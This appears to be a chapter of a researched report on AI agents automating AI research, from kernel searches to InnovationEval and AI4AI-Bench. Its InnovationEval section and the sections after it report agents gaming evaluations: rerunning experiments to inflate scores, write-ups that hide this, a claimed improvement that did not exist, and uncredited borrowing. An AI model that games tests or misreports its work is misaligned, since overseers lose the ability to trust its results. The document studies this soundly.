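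Another safeguard is to test kernels on a problem size that the model never sees. In *Metal-Sci*, Gallego (2026) had three models optimise scientific kernels on an Apple chip and then ran each winning kernel on one hidden size. A kernel by GPT-5.5 was 2.95 times as fast as the original on the visible sizes but only 0.23 times as fast on the hidden one. A kernel by Claude Opus 4.7 had sped up more than tenfold but gave wrong answers at the hidden size. Neither model needed to cheat for this to happen, because the score rewarded code that suited the visible sizes. The hidden test adds only one run at the end of the search.

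### Placing experts in a mixture-of-experts model

Software that serves a model to users also has to divide work among chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each word passes through only a few of them. Some experts are in heavy demand, so the GPUs that hold them fall behind while others sit idle. A load balancer makes extra copies of the busy experts and spreads them across the GPUs. It has to keep recomputing this arrangement as demand shifts.

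In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve at the University of California, Berkeley, to search for a faster balancing algorithm. The October 2025 version reports an algorithm 5 times as fast as the best-known baseline. A December extension, *Let the Barbarians In*, reports one 13 times as fast as a company's proprietary algorithm, with equally balanced GPUs. The search took five hours and cost at most $15. Another search in the same project used Hamilton's apportionment, a method for dividing seats in a legislature by population, to decide how many copies each expert should get.

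The 13-fold speedup applies only to computing the arrangement. If that step had taken 2% of the serving time, the new algorithm would save slightly less than 2%. Another case from the project affects hardware needs more directly. A search for ways to assign whole models to GPUs found one that was 20.9% cheaper than the published method. The search took an hour and cost at most $15.

The December paper covers ten tasks. Searching cost no more than $30 per task and found no improvement on one of them, sending data between cloud providers. Cheng and colleagues argue that systems software suits this kind of search because the important code is short, a simulator can replay past workloads with little computation, and solutions are easy to check, for example by confirming that a scheduler has assigned every job. They concede that such a simulator may not represent a complicated system faithfully,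 so gains in simulation still need testing on real machines.

Their survey of 31 doctoral students suggests a limit to how much such searches could speed up the research itself. Designing and evaluating solutions took about 40% of the students' time. Even if a search eliminated that time, the remaining 60% would keep the overall speed-up below 1.7×, unless AI also took over choosing problems, building simulators and writing papers.

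### Moving a kernel to another chip

A kernel written for one company's chip may not run on another's. CUDA, the most common language for kernels, is Nvidia's own. KernelFoundry mainly uses SYCL, which works on Intel, Nvidia and AMD chips. Code that does run may still be slow, because the best tile sizes and memory layout depend on the hardware.

Wiedemann and colleagues measured this loss by optimising kernels for the same 20 tasks on two Intel GPUs, one a separate graphics card and the other built into a processor, and then running each kernel on the other GPU. On each GPU, 70% of the kernels optimised for it ran faster than their counterparts from the other. By geometric mean, kernels moved to the built-in GPU took about 30% longer than those optimised for it, while kernels moved to the card took about 4% longer.

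On 20 single operations, the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels averaged a 1.42× speedup over PyTorch on an Nvidia H100 but almost none on an older Nvidia A6000. On 20 fused sequences of operations, the average speedup was about 1.6× on both chips. The comparison is rough, since PyTorch's own speed also differs between the chips, but it suggests that speedups from fusing operations transfer better between chips than speedups from tuning single operations.

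New chip generations make old kernels less valuable. Cao and colleagues note that Nvidia's move from Hopper to Blackwell chips brought new instructions that left earlier kernels short of the best possible speed. But repeating the search costs little, and the search system also works well on other chips. Kernel-Smith, for example, uses the same procedure for Nvidia GPUs and for those of MetaX, a Chinese manufacturer. If an agreement stopped the development of new chips, kernels would no longer go out of date, but searches would gradually use up the gains available on existing chips.

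### The utilisation ceiling

A chip has a peak rate of arithmetic, and a training run achieves only part of it. If u is the share of the peak that the run achieves, then

largest possible speed-up = 1/u

A run at 40% of the peak could speed up by at most 1/0.4 = 2.5×. Even perfect kernels probably couldn't reach that limit, because some of the lost time is spent waiting for data from other chips. If better kernels recovered half of the lost time, the run would take 70% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.4×. The full 2.5× would be a one-time gain equal to about ten months of algorithmic progress at the historical rate of threefold a year.

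Memory speed can lower the limit further. Gallego scores kernels against the "roofline", the highest speed that a chip's arithmetic and memory allow for an operation. An operation that does little arithmetic on each number it loads spends most of its time waiting for memory, however good the kernel. On three simple tasks of this sort, the final kernels reached 78% to 98% of the roofline on the hidden size, and the searches had gained at most 26% on the visible sizes. On a statistical sampling task, the models sped up the code by 7 to 11 times, but the correct final kernels still reached only about 10% of the roofline.

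Developers can exceed the 2.5× by changing the calculation itself. Many chips do more arithmetic per second on numbers with fewer digits, which raises the peak, and a different algorithm may need fewer operations. But both changes can affect what a model learns, so testing them requires a training run.

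## Agents that edit training code, from autoresearch to Anthropic's own work

Coding agents now also search for improvements to training code, testing each change with a training run. The smallest setup needs one GPU, while Anthropic and OpenAI run thousands of agents on research for their next models.

### Autoresearch: about a hundred training runs a night

Andrej Karpathy (2026), a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch as open source in March 2026. It is a stripped-down version of nanochat, his program for training small language models. Garry's List, which quotes his announcement, describes three files that matter: one that stays fixed, a training script of about 630 lines that only the agent edits, and a page of plain-text instructions on how to do research, which the human edits.

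The agent changes the script, trains a model for exactly five minutes and measures the model's error on text that wasn't in its training data. If the error falls, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old script and tries something else. At twelve runs an hour, the agent would complete 96 in an eight-hour night, close to the roughly 100 that the technology site Noqta gives.

The search is simpler than AlphaEvolve's because it keeps only one current script instead of a database of varied programs. A change that would help only in combination with a later one is therefore lost unless the agent tries both together. But the agent can change the script in any way a researcher could, including replacing the optimiser or the architecture.

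These experiments use very little compute. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a five-minute run at 40% of that rate uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A hundred such runs use about a thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for a single run. One GPU is also far below the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for hardware outside monitored facilities.

The five-minute rule affects what the agent finds. Because each run has a fixed time rather than a fixed amount of text, the score rewards faster code as well as better learning. A change that helps the model learn more from each word but slows each step may worsen the result of a five-minute run and still improve that of a five-day run. In a short run, a small model that processes a lot of text quickly can also beat a larger one that has barely started to learn. The best recipe for a short run on one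 GPU may therefore be a poor one for a long run on thousands. Checking this requires training a larger model with and without the changes, which costs far more than the search did.

An agent can also mistake luck for improvement. Two training runs with the same recipe usually end with slightly different errors, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary. If an agent tried a hundred changes that had no effect, the best result would still look better than average by about 2.5 standard deviations of this random variation. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will therefore keep some changes that do nothing. Repeating the promising runs with new random starts would remove most of these, but the agent would then test fewer ideas per night.

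Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a more expensive search and documents a failure of its results to transfer. Anthropic gave a team of agents running its Claude models an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share a method closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

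The agents had roughly ten times as many hours as two people work in a week, so the comparison favours them. Humans chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a method that works only on small models is much less useful for training a leading one.

### AutoTTS: searching for rules on stored answers

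An agent can also improve how a finished model uses inference compute, by running a replay search on stored answers. The usual starting point is a majority vote over many attempts at the same problem, and people have written several rules that save compute by stopping the vote early or abandoning weak attempts. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write such rules. Their system, AutoTTS, is named after test-time scaling, the general term for methods that use more inference compute to get better answers.

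A rule in AutoTTS is a short program called a controller. At each step, the controller can do one of five things:

- start a new attempt at the problem;
- continue an existing attempt by 500 tokens;
- probe an attempt, which reveals the answer the model would give if it stopped there;
- abandon an attempt;
- stop and give a final answer.

The aim is to maximise

share of correct answers − γ × compute used

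where γ sets how many correct answers a given saving is worth. Before the search began, Zheng and colleagues stored 128 attempts at each problem by each of four small Qwen3 models, with a probe result for every 500 tokens. To reduce the effect of luck, the team ran each controller 64 times on random selections of the stored attempts and averaged the results.

The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In each of five rounds, it read the earlier controllers and their scores, then wrote a better one. It could also read logs of every decision those controllers had made and see, for example, that one had abandoned attempts too soon. When Zheng and colleagues removed these logs, the final controller used 43% more compute and was 1.5 percentage points less accurate.

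A second design choice mattered more for accuracy. The team allowed each controller only one adjustable number, β, from which it has to calculate all the others. A higher β means a larger budget. The team added this restriction because the agent had otherwise written controllers with up to ten adjustable numbers and tuned them to the search problems, mostly by giving up on attempts very early. Those controllers used little compute but were inaccurate on new problems. The restriction raised average accuracy from 49.0% to 53.1%.

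Zheng and colleagues searched on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested the chosen controller on two competitions from 2025. Averages over the two new competitions and the four models, worked out from the paper's results, are:

| Method | Correct answers | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 64 attempts | 45.2% | 1,083,000 |
| Adaptive vote (stops when attempts agree) | 45.2% | 507,000 |
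| AutoTTS, β = 0.5 | 45.3% | 331,000 |
| AutoTTS, β = 1 | 47.1% | 622,000 |

The headline saving of 69.5% is correct, but it compares the third row with the first, and the plain vote is an easy method to beat. The hand-designed adaptive vote already saves more than half of the tokens at the same accuracy, and AutoTTS uses about 35% fewer tokens than the adaptive vote. On one of the four models, the adaptive vote used slightly fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate than AutoTTS at β = 0.5. Average accuracy was equal, but the controller gained more than four points on the 1.7-billion-weight model and lost up to about 1.8 points on each of the other three.

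The controller also worked outside the setting where the agent developed it. On a model based on Meta's Llama, at β = 1, it scored 27.2% with 534,000 tokens, while the 64-attempt vote scored 26.7% with 986,000. On graduate-level science questions, at β = 0.5, it matched the vote's accuracy with 70% fewer tokens, though the adaptive vote came close there too. The largest model in any of these tests had about 8 billion weights, so it's unclear how much a leading model would gain.

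The five rounds cost $39.90 and took 160 minutes. That price seems to include only the agent, since variants of the search that used the same stored attempts cost between $31 and $46. Generating the attempts at the 30 search problems took about 230 million tokens. At the usual two FLOP per weight for each token, that is under 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a single NanoGPT speedrun entry uses. Leading models would need far more compute per token, but a company that offers such a model to the public already generates attempts at problems continuously.

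In replay, a controller can only choose among steps already recorded, so replay can't test, for example, what would happen if the model received a hint halfway through. *From Pareto to Preference* (October 2026), a system of the same kind, widens the choice by recording up to five rounds in which the model revises its own answer. It tests controllers on ordinary processors without calling the model again, and hides which answers are correct so that controllers can't use that information to make their choices.

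A controller like this lets a monitored facility do more work with the same chips. If every job were a 64-attempt vote, the facility could handle about 3.3 times as many. If it already used the adaptive vote, the factor would be about 1.5, and jobs that need only one attempt would not benefit. The controller doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't directly reduce the compute needed for a training run. It can reduce the compute needed to produce worked solutions as training data and to run research agents that rely on many attempts.

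### Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up

Whenever Anthropic releases a new model, it asks that model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

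A well-tuned program could not be sped up this much. No program can exceed the chip's peak rate, so a 52-fold gain means the starting code used less than 2% of that peak, unless Claude also found a way to do less arithmetic. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and "should not be read as a real-world training speedup."

Anthropic considers the comparisons between models and with the human researcher more informative than the size of the speed-up, and this seems right. Claude and the researcher started from the same code. The researcher's estimated 4-fold speed-up halves the running time twice, and Claude's 52-fold speed-up halves it 5.7 times, so Claude got nearly three times as far on that scale. But the human estimate covers only one working day. A specialist with a month might find most of what Claude found, and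 Anthropic doesn't estimate that or say how much compute Claude used.

The test also gives the model the goal and the measure of success. Choosing what to try next in open-ended research is harder to score. To measure this skill, Anthropic's researchers collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could read how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had made the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 beat the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

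These figures make the models look better than they are, because the researcher had made a mistake in all 129 moments. When Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude may be useful for catching errors long before it can replace the person who directs the work. Inventing a new training method, the task in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, would be harder still.

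### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three figures for AI companies to publish: how much of a company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. To measure the first, Anthropic built an R&D Automation Index from internal work records, including Slack messages.

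The index rates work on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. At level 0, AI has no part in the work. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy, which includes finding the problem. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

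Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A model could systematically overrate work by a similar model, or accept an agent's confident report of success without checking it. Work records may also omit the conversations in which people decided what to do. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists two weaknesses that Anthropic acknowledges, the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work. The rise from 1% to 26% is probably too large to come from rating errors alone, but the exact share deserves little weight until outsiders repeat the measurement.

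Even an accurate share wouldn't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose Claude had taken over 26% of the work people used to do, and this work now took no time. The remaining work would take 74% of the original total time, so research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). In practice, people still supervise the work Claude leads, which lowers the figure.

Some AI-led work would also never have happened without AI. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Such work can raise the share of work that AI leads without freeing any researcher's time, although it may make the company's software more reliable.

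In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It checked more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20% as much compute as the inference it checks. A cooperative operator can evidently screen agents on this scale, but Anthropic's monitor screens for dangerous actions. A monitor that screened for AI research would have to recognise a forbidden subject in otherwise harmless work.

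### OpenAI's records of its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence comes mostly from records of how staff use coding agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives the main figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous running by one agent. In June, the agents' total was still below the humans'.

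A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of November 2026, estimates how often agents finish a task without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of task made a large difference:

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
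| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The figure for serving code is low even though kernel searches have produced good results in the same area. Those searches started with a reference implementation and an automatic test that someone had prepared, whereas an agent given an ordinary request has to work out for itself what the code should do and how to check it.

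The researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices probably changed over the year. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the rise. As people learn what agents are good at, they will give them more suitable work, which raises the success rate. But they may also come to trust agents with harder work, which lowers it.

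Use of the agents grew much faster than their success rate. By October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays a day, 11 times as many as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, up 62% in one month. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, about what a well-paid engineer costs in a year. The top tenth used at least $23,000 a day. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry that existing evidence, mostly capability benchmarks, may not reflect how far automation has gone. They propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. OpenAI's figures suggest this share is rising quickly, though list prices overstate what the company spends to run its own models.

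OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they attributed every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. The researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people. These are recollections from a few staff, but they are consistent with OpenAI's September finding that agents rarely did high-level planning.

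### How a 52-fold gain can coexist with slightly faster progress

The best test of these claims would be whether models are improving faster than before. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index. That is 17% faster, while the use of agents multiplied. The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, so the true difference could be zero or twice as large.

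The effect is much smaller than 52-fold for several reasons. First, Anthropic's test started with inefficient code, so most of the gain probably came from removing waste that a company's real training code no longer contains.

Second, speeding up code is only one part of research, and the other parts limit the total gain, just as the rest of a training run limits the benefit of a faster kernel. This is Amdahl's law. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing and optimising code. If agents made this part 4 times as fast, research as a whole would go about 1.29 times as fast. If agents made it 52 times as fast, the figure would be 1.42, and no improvement in coding alone could take it beyond 1.43. Going from 4 to 52 would therefore add little until agents took over the other 70% as well.

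Anthropic has run into this limit in its own work. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and review became the new bottleneck because people couldn't keep up. Staff working with the strongest models also produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before September needed at least one human intervention.

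Experiments also need chips. An agent can write a new training script in minutes, but testing it might take three days on a thousand GPUs. Running more experiments at once requires more GPUs. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the researchers also had more compute than before, so the agents don't account for the whole increase. Economic models differ on how far extra research labour can replace experiment compute.

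A survey of 101 OpenAI research staff who use coding agents every day gives a rough estimate of how much compute the agents are worth. The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best agents for three months. If that answer is accurate, a team with agents and 70% of its compute is about as productive as a team with all of its compute and no agents. Agents would then be worth as much as a 43% increase in compute (1/0.7 = 1.43), far less than a doubling. In a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. These are guesses about an unfamiliar trade, and three months is too short for the loss of compute to delay a long project much.

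Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, repeats that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Even a fourfold increase in output would not mean fourfold progress, because some of the additional output goes into side projects.

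Also, if agents are now making research much faster, the capability index would not yet show most of the effect, because a leading model takes months to plan, train and test. A model released in the autumn contains methods that researchers chose in the spring or earlier, when OpenAI's agents did less than a tenth of the work they did in October. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration in progress. METR's reviewers criticise Anthropic's argument for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before it is fully automated. The absence of level 5 work at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that little is changing.

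Nearly all of these measurements come from the companies that sell the models, and those companies choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" and warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. Autoresearch and AutoTTS are easier to check because outsiders can rerun the searches. But both work on small models, so they provide little evidence of how much an agent can improve the recipe for a leading one.

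## InnovationEval: asking agents to invent a training method

Autoresearch agents raise a score through many small edits to working code. Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test agents on a harder task, inventing a training method as good as one that people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports early results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Without internet access, the agents had to think of ideas, write the code, train models, analyse the results, and continue until they succeeded or gave up.

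Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a January 2026 paper that neither model had seen.

### How SDPO works

In post-training by reinforcement learning, a model usually attempts the same problem several times, and an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong. GRPO, a widely used method, then gives every token in an attempt the same credit:

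credit = reward for this attempt − average reward of the group

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Every token of a correct attempt then gets a credit of +0.75, and every token of a failed one gets −0.25, even if the failed program had only one wrong symbol. If all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, make use of the error message as well. SDPO puts the message, or a correct solution from the same group, into the model's prompt. The model then rereads its old attempt and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The credit is

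log (probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the model gave a wrong symbol a 60% chance before reading the error message and only 6% afterwards. The credit for that symbol is the log of the ratio, log 0.1, or about −2.3, while tokens whose probability hardly changes get a credit near zero. Training then moves the model towards the probabilities it assigns when it has the feedback. The extra step adds little computation because rescoring an existing attempt is much faster than generating a new one.

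SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy on a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO also matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many attempts.

### What the two agents achieved

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. Sol slightly improved the key measures, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method also slowed training considerably, so a comparison after the same number of training steps gives it more computing time than the baseline. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the parts of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. On the programming problems in the SDPO paper, where SDPO gained 7.6 percentage points, 15% would be about 1.1 points.

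Fable 5's method brought no improvement at all, although its write-up claimed one.

The agents had enough compute to run many experiments. In the SDPO paper's tests on science questions, each training run took about six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. An allowance of 3,000 GPU-hours would cover 125 runs of that size.

### Reruns and misleading write-ups

When their ideas failed to help, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results. As with autoresearch, picking the best of many runs can make a useless method look better. Both models' transcripts include reasoning that this would falsely inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

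Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did very little. They also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the methods, even where the models' own reasoning had named it. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. Omissions like these are harder to check than an invented result, because a reader has to find out what is missing.

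Agents' reports of their own research were already unreliable in 2025. *MLR-Bench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that coding agents often produced fabricated or invalid experimental results, in one case 80% of the time. The problem also affects tests with an automatic score. METR (2026) found in June that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes Fable's attempt to speed up the training of a small image classifier. Fable found real improvements, but people had to regrade its work to remove gains from exploiting the rules, and they reran the solution 200 times.

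Rerunning a small image classifier 200 times takes little compute, but at 24 GPU-hours a run, 200 repeats of a post-training experiment would take 4,800 GPU-hours, more than either agent had for its whole project. Ten repeats would usually expose a large gain that came from luck alone, but small gains need more repeats, and most real improvements in training are small. Someone also has to read the code and compare it with earlier work. An organisation that runs thousands of agents would therefore need either many human reviewers or automatic reviewers it could trust.

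### Having an idea and making it work

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study. The SDPO paper was probably in their training data, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Their task was therefore mostly to implement a known idea, but they still failed to match the paper's result.

Astra got the highest score of any model, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Astra mentioned neither SDPO nor any other source in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for "SDPO" while working. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. It then presented a different change, which contributed little to its score, as its main innovation. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it fell short too.

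A correct idea often fails at first because of some detail in the implementation, so having the idea is only part of the difficulty. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's training became much more stable when they kept the teacher from changing as fast as the student and used a different formula for the distance between the two sets of probabilities. A first version without such changes could easily look like a bad idea, and a researcher has to decide whether to keep repairing it. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that others had already shown to work.

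It is unclear how much this one experiment can tell us about AI research in general. The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because SDPO is a published success. Many human projects with the same budget would also have found nothing, and we would never have heard of them. A fairer comparison would give several human teams 3,000 GPU-hours and the same starting code, and count how many reached 15%.

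SDPO's advantage also depends on the task. After five hours of SDPO training, the small open model Olmo3-7B reached 80.0% accuracy on chemistry questions, compared with 57.5% using the better of two versions of GRPO. On biology questions, it did slightly worse with SDPO (52.8%) than with GRPO (55.8%). An agent's method could therefore achieve a small share of SDPO's gain on one set of problems and beat SDPO on another.

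Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with other papers. The papers will need to be recent, because a model that has already read about a method could recall it instead of inventing it. They also believe recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

AI can also greatly speed up research without inventing methods, if people supply the ideas. After an investigation with deep access to Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on research, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The effect is much larger than public models suggest, partly because the estimate includes unreleased models. The public can't fully check the estimate, since Anthropic redacted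 the analysis of what might hold research back. It is compatible with Epoch AI's result because InnovationEval measures what agents achieve alone, while Anthropic's agents work for researchers who choose the questions and can stop a bad project early. A monitored facility could also employ such researchers.

### Agent-written papers, graded by the original researchers

InnovationEval gave the agents a numerical target. Many research projects have no such target, so the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and one of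 the original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credits for GPUs, its own virtual machine and the open web. They did all the engineering without help, including setting up the GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. Both papers were clear rejections:

| | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
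|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The agents first proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, and the reviewers found some of them impressive. But the agents then tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got negative results and dropped them. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach in the days that followed. They treated weak tests of promising ideas as proof that the ideas were wrong, much as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO.

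More money would not have helped, because the agents didn't spend all they had. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the two runs used $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline.

The agents also had good reason to know that the papers weren't ready. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get regular reviews from a second agent and from outside AI tools. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text. One outside tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. The agents gave its opinion too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

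The two reviewers are also authors of the study. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind review would have problems too, since NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Such disagreement matters most for borderline papers, which these weren't. A run on one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all of the same failures, so the failures probably don't come from one model or one set of tools.

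Still, two papers are a very small sample, and adding more is slow because each needs an expert to spend days on the review. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team in AI as Normal Technology.

### AI4AI-Bench: ten training algorithms to improve

A larger test, *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), is less open-ended but scored automatically. It uses the code of ten research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU to improve the algorithm, with a quick, rough measure to guide it. Its code then trains a model from scratch for up to twelve hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the result. The original code gets the same time and hardware. Because only the code carries over, an agent can't submit a model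 it has already trained.

The ten projects use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert them all to one scale. A model that knows nothing scores 0 and the original algorithm scores 0.1. Above that,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) ÷ (best possible − original)

In one task, a model trained with the original code followed 42.4% of instructions correctly. The best agent raised this to 62.2%, closing 34% of the gap to 100%, and scored 0.41.

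Six models made 290 attempts, and most of the models were run at several settings for how long they reason. The average score was 0.166, and Claude Opus 5 did best with 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, which means they were worse than the original code.

These averages make the agents look weaker than they are. On some tasks, the "best possible" result is a theoretical limit that no algorithm could reach, such as predicting every word of a text with certainty. Some of the 124 failures also missed the original's result by a margin too small to mean anything, while 19 attempts produced no usable model. Results for single tasks are easier to interpret:

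| Training algorithm | Measure | Original | Best of 29 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Programming problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| On-policy distillation | Competition mathematics solved | 43.6% | 44.9% |
| Preference optimisation | Instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | Puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% |
| One-shot pruning | Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 |

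On-policy distillation is closely related to SDPO. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model corrects each token of a model's own outputs, whereas in SDPO the model corrects itself. Only 5 of the agents' 29 attempts to improve on-policy distillation beat the original, by at most 1.3 points, which could be luck. This is consistent with the InnovationEval finding that agents find it hard to improve a post-training method that is already good.

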